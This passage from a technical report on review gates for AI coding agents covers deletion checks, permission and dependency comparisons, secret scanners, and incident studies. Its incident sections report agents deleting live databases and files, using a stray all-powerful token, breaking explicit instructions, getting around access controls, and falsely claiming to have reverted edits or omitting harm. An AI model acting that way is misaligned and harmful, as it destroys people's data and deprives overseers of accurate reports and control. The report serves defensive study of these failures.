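| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 17 |

The warning went back to the agent, so it's a first response to this kind of deletion that takes no reviewer's time. Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents couldn't compile code or run tests, which may have made a proper repair harder, so the rates could be lower in ordinary work. The comparison between the two columns is still sound because only the warning differed.

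The scoring rules can also help a team reduce false alarms about deleted files. Wynter didn't count a file as removed if Git recognised it as renamed, with at least 50% of its text in common, or if a file of the same name existed elsewhere in the project. Wynter did count a file as removed if nothing was left in it except blank lines, comments, braces and import statements.

### How often rollback works

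Published studies contain more data on how often teams roll back changes than on how often rollbacks succeed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers mitigated 15.2% of incidents by rollback, restoring earlier code or libraries in 8.9% of incidents and earlier settings in 6.3%. In *Failures and Fixes* (2020), rollback helped resolve five incidents. Neither figure is a success rate, because incidents where rollback failed would be counted among those engineers resolved some other way.

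*Failures and Fixes* explains that rollback may not be enough because it doesn't restore all of a system's stored data and becomes harder when one deployment bundles several changes. In one incident, an engineer had deployed a change by itself so that it would be "safe and easy to rollback". *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) similarly notes that software can restore a script's earlier code automatically, but changes to data or its structure may need a person to step in.

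Agent tools still offer little support for undoing changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion.

### False alarms from routine clean-up

Deletions are common in healthy projects, and most need no review. Developers remove expired test data, drop tables they created an hour earlier, and replace servers whenever a new operating system version comes out.

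The best way to filter deletions is to check whether they remove data that exists nowhere else. Terraform's plan gives the type of every resource, so a team can list the types that store data, such as databases, disks and file stores, and flag only deletions of those types. For migrations, the gate can exempt dropping a table that the same change creates. It could also check whether a column is empty before the script drops it and pass the change if it is, although this requires read access to the live database.

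Deleted code does not need to be flagged as irreversible. A large deletion or a deleted test may still justify a review on other grounds, but a gate that treats a 900-line clean-up as irreversible wastes attention that reviewers should give to a two-line migration.

### Making a deletion reversible

Besides reviewing deletions before they happen, a team can limit the damage a mistaken one would do. This lowers *L* instead of relying on *c*, the chance that a reviewer notices the mistake.

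GitLab spreads the removal of a column over three releases. The first makes the program ignore the column and removes all code that refers to it, the second drops the column, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. This is mainly to avoid downtime, but it also protects data. If a forgotten feature still needs the column, it will probably fail after the first release, while the data is still there and the team can revert the code. GitLab expanded its explanation of the first step after a production incident (*Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs*). A gate can enforce the order by blocking any migration that drops a column unless an earlier release already ignores it.

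With delayed deletion, the program hides a record or renames a table, and a scheduled job destroys it after a fixed period. The delay has to be longer than the gap between uses, so 30 days won't protect a column used only for the annual tax report. Keeping the data also takes up storage and may conflict with a legal duty to erase a customer's data promptly.

Snapshots don't require a delay. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, saves a copy before every file deletion, overwrite, settings change or database write. Its claim that no action within the system's control is then truly irreversible goes too far, since a snapshot can fail, and restoring one can erase later work. It recommends human approval for sending emails and calling outside services, which it says may be permanent. Waghmare and Sufi add a necessary safeguard: the gate must confirm that the snapshot exists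 before allowing the action, and apply the action's original, stricter rating if there is no snapshot.

A team should also check what its agent's undo feature covers. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs the file edits it makes with its own tools and keeps the latest 50 in memory for a quick undo. That log doesn't include files the agent deletes through shell commands, so OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project in a hidden second Git repository. These snapshots can restore project files but not a remote database.

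Whether a snapshot can replace review depends on how reliably it restores. In the first section's example, a $60 review of a table deletion saved an expected $1,000. If a snapshot restores the table with probability *s*, and the interruption costs little, the review saves only $1,000 × (1 − *s*), which is less than its $60 cost once *s* is above 94%.

A team can measure how often its restores work, unlike the chance of a mistaken deletion. To show with 95% confidence that restores work more than 94% of the time, it needs 49 successful trial restores in a row. But the trials have to resemble a real loss. If the agent's account can delete the snapshots along with the table, 49 successful restores from intact snapshots are no evidence that the team could recover.

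## Changes to permissions, credentials and dependencies

The permissions on an agent's account determine whether it can delete a team's snapshots, and teams often set permissions in files that an ordinary change can edit. These edits may be only one line long and usually do no immediate harm, but they allow later code or a later agent run to do more.

Suppose the login change from the first section adds the line "contents: write" to deploy.yml. The next deployment works as before, but everything that runs in that pipeline job can now alter the repository, including any outside component the job uses. If a faulty release of such a component damages the repository three months later, there may be no new change for a gate to flag, so the best time to check the access is when someone grants it.

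The usual standard is least privilege, the principle that each person, program or agent should have only the access its task requires. A simple program can compare permissions before and after a change to tell whether access has increased, but it can't judge what access the task requires.

### Comparing permissions before and after

GitHub gives each workflow job a temporary credential, the workflow token, for working with the repository. As Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu explain in *Granite* (2025), the token covers 16 scopes, such as the repository's contents, its pull requests and its deployments. Most scopes have three levels: none, read and write. A gate can compare them in three steps:

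1. Read the permissions in the current workflow and in the proposed one.
2. Fill in the defaults. If a workflow declares any permission, GitHub sets the undeclared ones to none. If it declares nothing, the repository's default applies, which may include write access to most scopes.
3. Compare the levels for each job and flag any scope that rises.

The second step is the reason to compare permissions instead of searching the new lines for "write":

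| Edit | Search for "write" | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "contents: read" becomes "contents: write" | Flags it | Flags it |
| The change deletes the whole list of permissions | Misses it | Flags it if the default is broader |
| The change adds only "issues: write" to a workflow that had write access to everything | Flags it | Passes it, because access has fallen |

A gate can also give the scopes different weights. Moazen and colleagues rate write access as critical for contents and deployments, high risk for pull requests and low risk for issues. Write access to pull requests needs particular care because it may let a program approve changes, which could undermine the gate.

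Access can also widen without any edit to the permissions. All the steps in a job share its token, so an outside component added to a job with write access gets that access too. The gate should also flag new components in jobs with write access.

Many existing workflows don't follow least privilege. Moazen and colleagues estimated which permissions each step needed in 12,915 jobs from popular GitHub repositories. In 46.3% of the jobs, at least one step could use a permission that only another step needed. This figure overstates the danger, because some excess access only lets a step read public information. The researchers ran 39 of these jobs and recorded what each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step had more access than it used, but the number fell to 14 when the researchers excluded three kinds of read access that anyone has on a public repository.

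Comparing permissions before and after a change avoids flagging all this existing excess, and it doesn't need a list of what each component requires. Such lists are unreliable. Researchers checked 178 uses of components against the list used for the 46.3% estimate. The list had no entry for 55 of them and disagreed with the recorded behaviour in 18 of the other 123.

The same method works for the access policies of cloud services, which specify who may do what to which resource. Suppose a policy lets a billing program "read" the files in an invoices folder. If a change replaces "read" with "*", which stands for every action, the program can also delete the invoices. The gate has to expand wildcards before comparing the two versions.

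Access policies are often in a different file from the workflow that applies them, so a gate that checks only the workflow file can miss policy changes. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 20 repositories in which a workflow or policy file relies on other files. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the main file untouched, all during ordinary development. Hossen chose the repositories because they were built this way, so the share elsewhere may be lower. A gate can avoid the problem by comparing the permissions in Terraform's plan, which combines all the files Terraform loads.

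### What each check compares

| Signal | What the gate compares | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Token scopes | The level of each scope, with defaults filled in | A new release job that needs to publish something |
| Access policies | Who may do what to which resource | A role that someone has split or renamed |
| File modes | Whether Git marks a file as executable | A new script that people are meant to run |
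| Secrets | Added text against known credential formats | Test passwords and sample keys |
| Network destinations | Hosts and addresses against those already in use | Links in comments and documentation |
| Dependencies | Package names and the versions allowed | A range widened to let in security fixes |
| Lockfiles | Exact versions and sources against the declared ones | A routine refresh of indirect dependencies |
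| Agent settings | Allowed and denied actions, files and hosts | A new rule that lets the agent run the tests |

Making an existing file executable changes its mode in Git from 100644 to 100755 without adding or deleting any lines. This is a weak signal, since an executable file does nothing until something runs it. Git doesn't record which users may read or write a file, so the gate should also search scripts for commands such as "chmod 777", which lets every user on a machine alter a file.

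Network checks have to cover both outgoing and incoming connections. For outgoing connections, the gate looks for hosts the project hasn't used before. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains. For incoming connections, a common warning sign is the address 0.0.0.0. A program that listens on it may accept connections from any network, according to *GLITCH* (2022), which describes a tool for finding security problems in infrastructure code. Programs in containers often have to listen on that address, so this check raises many false alarms.

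Research on infrastructure code uses the term "security smells" for patterns such as hard-coded secrets and unrestricted network addresses. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) found both in scripts for these two server configuration tools, as an earlier study had for a third tool, Puppet. Administrator rights for default users appeared in the Chef and Puppet scripts but not in the Ansible ones. *IntelliSA* (2026) stresses that a smell is only a sign of a possible weakness. These findings are a reason to review an edit that introduces a smell, but they don't show how often such edits lead to break-ins.

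### How accurate secret scanners are

A secret scanner searches text for known credential formats, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters. Many scanners also flag strings that look unusually random. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine of them:

| Scanner | Precision | Flags per real secret |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 75% | 1.3 |
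| Gitleaks | 46% | 2.2 |
| An unnamed commercial tool | 25% | 4 |
| Five of the other six | Under 7% | More than 14 |

GitHub's scanner had the best precision but found only 6% of the secrets. *AssetHarvester* (2024), which introduces a competing tool, also reports poor results for nine existing scanners, with precision under 50% and recall under 41%. It attributes the low precision to overly general patterns. The scanners have changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current products.

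More recent work suggests that teams should test scanners on their own code. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) compared three scanners on artificial examples and on 292,527 lines of real code. The scanners' ranking by false alarms on the artificial examples reversed on the real code. One of the three was Mishra's own, and the test covered only ten credential types that all three could detect. No difference in recall was statistically significant.

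Several scanners run together still miss some credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 credentials from the JavaScript files that web applications send to browsers. Even combined, the nine scanners it tested missed 27 of them, about one in seven. Those were finished files, so the share could differ for the source code that a gate checks.

Low precision matters less for credentials than for most signals. A developer can often recognise a test password in seconds, so the review effort *R* is small, while a leaked key for a live service can be very expensive. The gate should scan every commit in a pull request, because a key stays in the history even if a later commit removes it. If the key is real, the team has to cancel it and issue a new one, even if the line has been deleted.

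### New and loosened dependencies

A project declares the packages it uses in a manifest, such as requirements.txt or package.json. A lockfile records the exact versions that the package manager chose, including the packages that those packages need in turn. A gate can compare four things:

- **Names.** A new name brings in code from outside. The gate should also check that the package exists, because language models sometimes invent names and an attacker could publish malicious code under one.
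- **Version ranges.** "requests==2.31.0" allows one version, while "requests>=2.31.0" also allows later releases that nobody on the team has seen.
- **Known vulnerabilities.** Public databases list the affected versions of each package.
- **Agreement with the lockfile.** Each locked version should fall within the declared range and come from the expected source.

Refreshing indirect dependencies often changes hundreds of lines in a lockfile without changing the manifest. The gate should flag mismatches between the two files and new package sources, not every lockfile edit. For JavaScript projects, "npm ci" stops with an error if the lockfile doesn't match package.json.

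Agents seem to add dependencies in only a small share of their changes. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found a new dependency in 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests from AIDev, and 75.0% of those specified a version. At that rate, a team could realistically have a person approve every new dependency.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev but counted far more new dependencies. Its figures imply that agents' pull requests added about 24,000, while the other study's figures imply that only about 350 pull requests added any. A new project can add dozens of packages at once, but those 350 would have to average almost 70 each to reach that total. The studies probably also differ in what they count as a new dependency, so a team should measure its own rate before setting such a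 rule.

Singla and colleagues then looked for versions with vulnerabilities that were public when the pull request was opened:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| With a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a safe version was available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |

Agents' changes also removed 826 vulnerable dependencies, 98 fewer than they introduced, while people's changes removed 1,316 more than they introduced. The two groups weren't doing the same tasks, so this doesn't prove that agents choose dependencies less well. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each and agents' fewer than two, so the human group may have included more large clean-ups.

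If a gate flagged every added or updated dependency, only about 1 in 41 of its flags on agents' work would concern a known vulnerability. Checking each version against a vulnerability database first would remove most of the false alarms. A safe version usually exists, so the gate can also send the change back to the agent to fix before involving a person.

A test from November 2026 suggests agents usually act on such feedback. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for outside packages but didn't mention dependencies. It counted a declared version as stale if it excluded the latest release. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

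GitHub Actions workflows account for 30 of each agent's stale runs. In these workflows, both agents wrote an old version number from memory every time, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. In the other five package systems, the stale rates were only 10% and 22%, largely because the agents often used commands that look up the latest release.

When the researchers' tool blocked the stale version and named a newer one, the agents switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 cases and 52 of 54. But the agents had chosen some of the old versions deliberately. In one task, both agents usually chose an old release of Kotlin because the project had to run on an old version of Java. A gate should let the agent state such a reason and pass it to a reviewer.

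Sharma and colleagues treat the latest release as the safe choice because older ones may have known vulnerabilities. Some teams instead wait several days before accepting an update, because a new release may be malicious and nobody has had much time to notice. Waiting leaves them exposed to known flaws for longer. A check for known vulnerabilities avoids part of this conflict, because it accepts an older version unless someone has reported a problem with it.

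### Edits to the agent's own settings

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can keep Claude Code's permission settings in version control and distribute them to all their developers. One edit to these settings can therefore affect many later runs. Claude Code enforces the settings itself. Instructions in CLAUDE.md influence what the model attempts, but Anthropic notes that they don't change what the program allows. The permission comparison can therefore ignore CLAUDE.md, though a path rule should still cover it.

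OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample profile for Codex. Three invented edits to it show how little text it takes to widen access:

| Edit | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| Delete the line that denies access to .env files | Access to files that often hold passwords |
| Change the .devcontainer folder from "read" to "write" | The ability to alter the settings for its own working environment |
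| Replace "*.github.com" with "*" in the allowed domains | Access to any public host that the profile doesn't deny |

The first edit only deletes a line, so a search of the added text would miss it. The gate has to compare the complete lists of allowed and denied items before and after the change.

Codex and Claude Code already restrict some of these edits. By default, Codex can't write to a project's .codex, .agents and .git folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code applies special rules to edits of its own settings and of files such as .npmrc, which configures a package manager, and a general permission to edit files doesn't override these rules. Anthropic also prevents a repository's settings from starting a session in the mode that skips permission prompts. But a developer can still turn on that mode, which also skips the prompts for the protected files.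 These protections also don't apply when a person or a different agent proposes the edit, so the gate should still compare the settings before a merge.

Such flags would probably be rare. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 58% of agent configuration files in public repositories had never changed after their first commit. Only 31 of 6,145 (0.5%) declared limits on permissions, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, although the paper describes its detection method as fragile. Most projects therefore have no earlier limits in the repository to compare a change with. When a change declares permissions for the first time, the gate should compare them with the agent's defaults.

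In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the same Markdown file contains the agent's instructions and its permissions. Khelifi and colleagues explain that a header at the top sets the events that start the agent, its permissions and the tools it can use. In one of their examples, the header lets the agent edit issues but limits it to adding three labels. A gate can compare these headers the same way it compares ordinary workflow permissions, but it has to treat limits like the number of labels as permissions too.

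### A compromised build component

In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component that GitHub workflows use to identify which files have changed. Moazen and colleagues report that the attacker redirected several of its version tags to malicious code, which exposed credentials in workflow logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

A version tag is a label that a component's owner can move to different code. The affected projects' workflows referred to the same tag before and after the attack, so a gate that compared the text of their files would have found no change. A check that recorded which commit the tag pointed to could have revealed the move, but not that the new code was malicious, and owners also move tags for routine releases.

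Projects can avoid this exposure by referring to the exact commit instead of a tag. A gate can require this when someone first adds a component, but it would then stop almost every new workflow that an agent writes. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, both agents used movable tags in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs without the tool. With it, they switched to the suggested commit in 56 of 58 cases. An exact commit protects against later tampering, but not against code that was already malicious when it was chosen.

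Checking token scopes would have helped less. Tighter scopes limit what someone can do with a stolen workflow token, but the attack also exposed API keys and private keys, which those scopes don't control. Tighter scopes would have helped more in a 2026 attack that Moazen and colleagues describe, in which compromised JavaScript packages used a job's write access to put stolen secrets in the victims' repositories. A read-only token would have blocked that step, but not the theft.

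### Access that an agent already has

All these comparisons detect only increases in access, so they can't show that an agent had too much to begin with. OpenAI explains that Codex runs with a real user's permissions by default and needs a sandbox, a restricted environment, to limit what it can do. Without such limits, an agent using a developer's account can delete any database the developer can, and a gate would have no permission change to flag. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database.

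A team therefore has to limit the agent's access before the agent starts work. For example, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. A team can also compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used over the past few months, much as Moazen and colleagues did for workflow steps. Some unused permissions will be needed for rare tasks, such as restoring a backup, so a person should check the list before the team removes any permissions.

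## What incident reports say about the signals

Many reports of deleted databases and leaked credentials involve an agent that had more access than its task required. These reports allow a different test from the one in research on ordinary bugs. For each failure, we can ask what a program could have detected beforehand, at which gate, and whether it would have raised a flag.

### Three collections of incidents

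Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied failures that happened during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They started with 16,586 issues (problem reports from users) in the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. The researchers read these and confirmed 547, of which they rated 326 (60%) as high or critical in severity. One failure can count in several rows of this table:

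| What the agent did | Failures | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24% |
| Got around an access control | 100 | 18% |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 16% |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | 8% |
| Damaged the working environment or pipeline | 24 | 4% |

The most common failure is also one of the hardest for a gate to detect. If a developer tells an agent in conversation not to change the configuration, the gate has no record of that instruction and can enforce it only if the team has also written it as a path rule.

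More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. This doesn't show that such tasks fail more often, because people may give agents more of them. The severity ratings are a slightly better guide. About two thirds of the failures in these tasks were rated high or critical, compared with fewer than half in documentation and optimisation.

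The Agent Incident Registry covers a wider range of events. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged the duplicates into 487 records. Each record needs a source that the researchers could open and a supporting quotation. Only 184 records involve real harm, because many of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was harmed. In 92 records the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm.

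For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed. Too few sources explain whether the harm was reversible for the researchers to analyse reversibility. The registry therefore largely lacks the two facts that would help most in judging a gate.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a third collection, built for a project called ROGUE-AI. The researchers' AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked each one against the most detailed source they could open. They found 253 incidents, and 244 passed the check. In 199 of those, the agent involved chose the action that caused the harm, and the researchers could test the incident without training a model.

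Of the 199, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 harmful incidents.

Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 incidents from actual use, occurring in 32 of them. The most common cause was a "wrong target", where the agent acted on the wrong database, path, account, amount or environment. This caused 23 incidents. Another 21 came from "unchecked authority", where an agent took a high-impact step that would normally need someone's confirmation. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents in the whole set of 199.

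The collections overlap, so a team can't add their totals together. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in both the registry and ROGUE-AI.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

An incident report usually names a cause, but a single event can't show that the harm would have been avoided without it. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuild incidents offline and run each one with and without the hazard, the part of the environment that the report blames:

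1. **State the claim.** An AI agent extracts the task, the environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm from the report. For Replit, the task is to fix a bug, the hazard is a test suite that uses the live database, and the harm is the loss of live records.
2. **Build the incident version.** Another agent recreates the situation with invented data and ordinary tools. It may not add any rule, pressure or hint that the report lacks.
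3. **Build the control.** The control has the same task but lacks the hazard. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database.
4. **Check the pair.** A reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version and in no control. A careful script must cause no harm in either. A model from a different company also reviews the design.
5. **Run the models.** Each of five models attempts the task three times in each version.
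6. **Inspect the result.** A program checks the files, database rows, messages and network records that remain. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

The estimated effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

*effect* = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

The researchers then test whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose 7 of 15 sessions with the hazard cause harm, and none of the 15 without it do. If the hazard made no difference, all 7 harmful sessions would fall in the group with the hazard only about 0.3% of the time. With 3 harmful sessions instead of 7, the figure is 11%, which is too high to rule out chance.

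Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of those without it. The individual replications came out as follows:

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| More harm with the hazard, and chance is an unlikely explanation | 32 |
| Some harm with the hazard, but too little to rule out chance | 23 |
| No harm in any session with the hazard | 51 |
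| No control to compare with | 2 |

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, compared with 53% in the main runs with the five models. The higher figure includes 23 replications where only older or weaker models repeated the harm, and 16 that produced it after the researchers adjusted the setup, for example by giving the agent more turns. Finding no harm in 15 sessions of a replication doesn't rule out the incident, since the true rate could still be as high as about 20%.

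The 18% to 33% range applies only where the hazard is present, and nobody knows how often that is, so it isn't the failure rate of everyday work either. Results may also differ in commercial products. The researchers ran Codex CLI and Claude Code on ten replications of destructive actions, three times each and without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same replication.

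To find out why agents took harmful steps, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the same model choose again, changing one thing at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the hazard. This matters for a gate because a harmful action that is part of the normal work may look just like a harmless one.

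### Losses that began with a command

**Replit.** In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr, which had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. In the ROGUE-AI version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search page. A README file warns that the preview, test and live versions share a database, and the test setup recreates one of its tables. If the agent runs "make test" to check its fix, it wipes 1,206 live records.

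A gate that checks commands would almost certainly allow "make test", because teams want agents to test their work. A gate before merging would act too late, because the agent runs the tests before it proposes the change. The test settings gave an earlier warning sign because they contained the address of the live database. A program could compare the test and live settings without interpreting any other code, but the usual signals don't include this comparison. A check for unfamiliar network addresses wouldn't flag the address, because the project already uses it.

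ROGUE-AI reconstructs the mechanism where a report leaves it out, so the original deletion may have happened differently. Al Hasan and Biswas describe the agent as running unauthorised commands. If the real agent typed a deletion command directly, checking against a simple list of dangerous commands might have caught it.

The models also behaved very differently in this replication. The records disappeared in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 further attempts, and Codex CLI and Claude Code stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze.

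Claude Code removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club by running `terraform destroy`, according to Wang and colleagues. This command deletes every resource Terraform manages, as recorded in its state file. Even a crude list of dangerous commands would include it, so a gate that checks commands before they run should have stopped it for human review.

The flag alone might not have been enough, because the command is the same whether the state file describes a temporary copy or the live site. The reconstructed incident involves an old state file, so an approver who judged the command only by its name could have made the same mistake as the agent. The gate should show the approver the list of resources Terraform will delete.

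**PocketOS.** PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the live database and the backups, which were on the same volume.

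PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation on the account. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call the service directly. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a direct request took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee tells another customer, who had lost a volume earlier, on 13 April, that such deletions are permanent.

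When Crane wrote, the data still seemed lost, and PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

Several signals were available before the deletion, but a typical gate could have missed them all:

- **The stored token.** A secret scanner could have flagged it when someone committed the file, provided that the file was in the repository and the scanner knew the token's format. Crane doesn't say whether the file was in version control.
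- **The command.** The agent used "curl", an everyday program for sending web requests. A list containing "rm -r", "DROP TABLE" and "git push --force" would have missed the request. A search for "delete" that ignores capital letters would have found "volumeDelete" in it, as would a rule that stops every command not already known to be safe.
- **The destination.** PocketOS already used Railway, so a check for unfamiliar hosts would have passed.

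The request identified the volume only by a long code, so even if the gate had stopped the request, a reviewer would have had to look up the code to learn that the volume held live data.

**Kiro.** The Financial Times blamed Amazon's coding agent Kiro for a December 2025 fault that interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Amazon disputes the story. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, in which Kiro had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review its work. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the fault lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

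Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had enquired about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". AWS said, according to The Stack, that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

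The Financial Times and Amazon agree that the role had too much access, but Amazon's response doesn't describe what Kiro did with that access. Comparing permissions could have flagged the role only if someone had widened its access in a version-controlled file. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, a gate that checks commands before they run would probably have flagged it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

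Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat the press version as fact in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a separate study of 695 incidents, writing that Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's summary, in which peer review became mandatory only after the incident. ROGUE-AI can't settle the matter because no model repeated the deletion in its cloud version of the incident, and the reports give too little detail about the events that led up to it.

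Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, destroyed documents while reorganising them. iCloud had replaced the local copies with empty placeholders and kept the contents online. The agent copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`.

Most lists of dangerous commands include "rm -rf", so a gate should have flagged the command. A reviewer might still have approved the deletion, since removing the originals is a sensible step once the copies are safe. This was the only replication in which both Codex CLI and Claude Code caused harm, and they did so in all six sessions.

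### Failures that left a diff

Some failures did come from a change that a gate could have inspected. In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform for running web code. According to the issue that Al Hasan and Biswas examined, the developer told the agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent edited wrangler.toml, which holds the service's deployment settings, and the system failed to start. It also imported a package without checking that the platform supported it, which crashed the live service and forced an emergency rollback.

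A path rule for deployment settings would have flagged the first mistake. A dependency check would have flagged the second if the package was new to the project. The agent pushed its code without waiting for the developer, so the repository would have had to enforce these rules.

The same agent claimed to have reverted its edit and said that the diff showed no changes, although the edit was still there. A gate that calculates the diff itself isn't affected by false claims like these, which is an important advantage because they are common. In ROGUE-AI, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

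In another issue, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour debugging session and added 555 lines that didn't work. Any sensible size limit would flag a change of 3,976 lines, but if the developer hadn't committed the old code, the flag would have come too late to save it. The developer described 23 days of work as compromised, which doesn't show whether any of it was uncommitted.

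The usual signals can miss a harmful change even when there is a diff to check. Coding agents at several companies pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts, an incident that Wang and colleagues class as unchecked authority. Git doesn't count lines in image files, so the changes would have had little or no churn. An ordinary secret scanner can't read a password in a picture, and a gate on the company's own repository wouldn't run when the agent pushed to a different one. The most useful signal would have been the public destination.

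### The signals against the cases

| Case | What a program could have detected | Gate | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, as rebuilt | Tests that use the live database | Before the command | No, because "make test" looks harmless |
| DataTalks.Club | "terraform destroy" and the list of resources | Before the command | Yes |
| PocketOS | A token stored in a file | Before merging | Only if the file was in the repository and the scanner knew the format |
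| PocketOS | "volumeDelete" in a web request | Before the command | Only with a broad search or a list of safe commands |
| Kiro | A role with too much access | Before merging | Only if someone widened it in a tracked file |
| Kiro | The reported deletion of an environment | Before the command | Probably, if the press account is right |
| iCloud files | "rm -rf" | Before the command | Yes, but the deletion would have looked reasonable |
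| Cloudflare service | An edit to deployment settings, and perhaps a new package | Before merging | Yes |
| 3,421 deleted lines | Size and deletions | Before merging | Yes, but too late for uncommitted work |
| Public screenshots | New image files and a public destination | Before pushing | Not with line counts or a text scanner |

The first five incidents had no diff to inspect when the harm occurred. A gate before merging could at best have caught an earlier mistake, such as storing the PocketOS token. The cases aren't a random sample, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such incidents are, and none of the three collections records how often a diff existed. But wrong targets were the most common cause of harm in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, and an agent can act on the wrong target without editing a file.

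The cases also show why a list of dangerous commands isn't enough. The commands "make test" and "terraform destroy" don't identify the system they will affect, and the PocketOS request identified its target only by a code. The danger came from settings outside the command, such as a database address, a state file or a token's permissions.

A gate can check some of these settings before it allows a command. It can find the database address in the current configuration and the account the credentials belong to, then look both up in the team's list of live systems. It could then flag "make test" in the Replit case and pass it in a project whose tests use a temporary database. This is still a structural signal, but it requires a complete and current list, and it wouldn't have detected the stray token until the agent tried to use it.

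### What the reports can't establish

Incident reports make these failures look easier to predict than they were, because the reader already knows which detail mattered. A search for "delete" would have caught the PocketOS request, but it would also flag an agent that removes a temporary file or reads a page about deleting accounts. The reports contain no count of these false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate precision.

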